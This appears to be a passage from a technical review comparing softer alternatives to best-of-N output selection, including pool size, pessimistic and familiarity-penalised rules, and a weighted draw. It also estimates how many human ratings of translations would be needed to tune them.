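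A smaller pool is the obvious alternative to softer selection, since it also weakens selection and it saves computation. In the second test by Khalaf and colleagues, tuning N also allowed best-of-N to be stopped at its peak, so the softer draw's main advantage was that it still worked with a large pool. The familiarity penalty has the best evidence of improving on a well-chosen N, but that evidence comes only from reasoning tasks and one small generator.

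Tuning any of these methods requires some measure of true quality, and HedgeTune requires it explicitly. The best β for the pessimistic rule depends on the reward model's error and on how rare good outputs are, and a developer normally knows neither. Yu and colleagues can train their predictor on unlabelled outputs, but they still need correct answers to check the weight of the penalty.

Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten prompts were enough to choose a nearly optimal β, but they used a gold model, which gives the same output the same score every time. Human ratings of translations are much noisier. If the difference between two translations' ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the average difference over ten segments has a standard error of more than 6 points, which is larger than most of the gains a developer hopes to detect.

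None of these four papers tests its softer rule for choosing translations. Jinnai and colleagues checked on German–English data that average similarity identifies outputs near the centre of the pool, but they did not select translations with the combined rule. The closest methods with human ratings are the two-stage method and the rank-averaging ensembles, which also avoid selecting by one score alone.

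Tuning the weighted draw for translation would take fairly few ratings, because changing λ changes only the candidates' probabilities and the same ratings can be used for every value. If professionals rated all 16 candidates for each of 50 segments, the 800 ratings would be enough to compute the expected quality on those segments at every λ, including λ = 0 and the ordinary maximum. They could also be used to compute how quality changes with pool size, up to 16 candidates.
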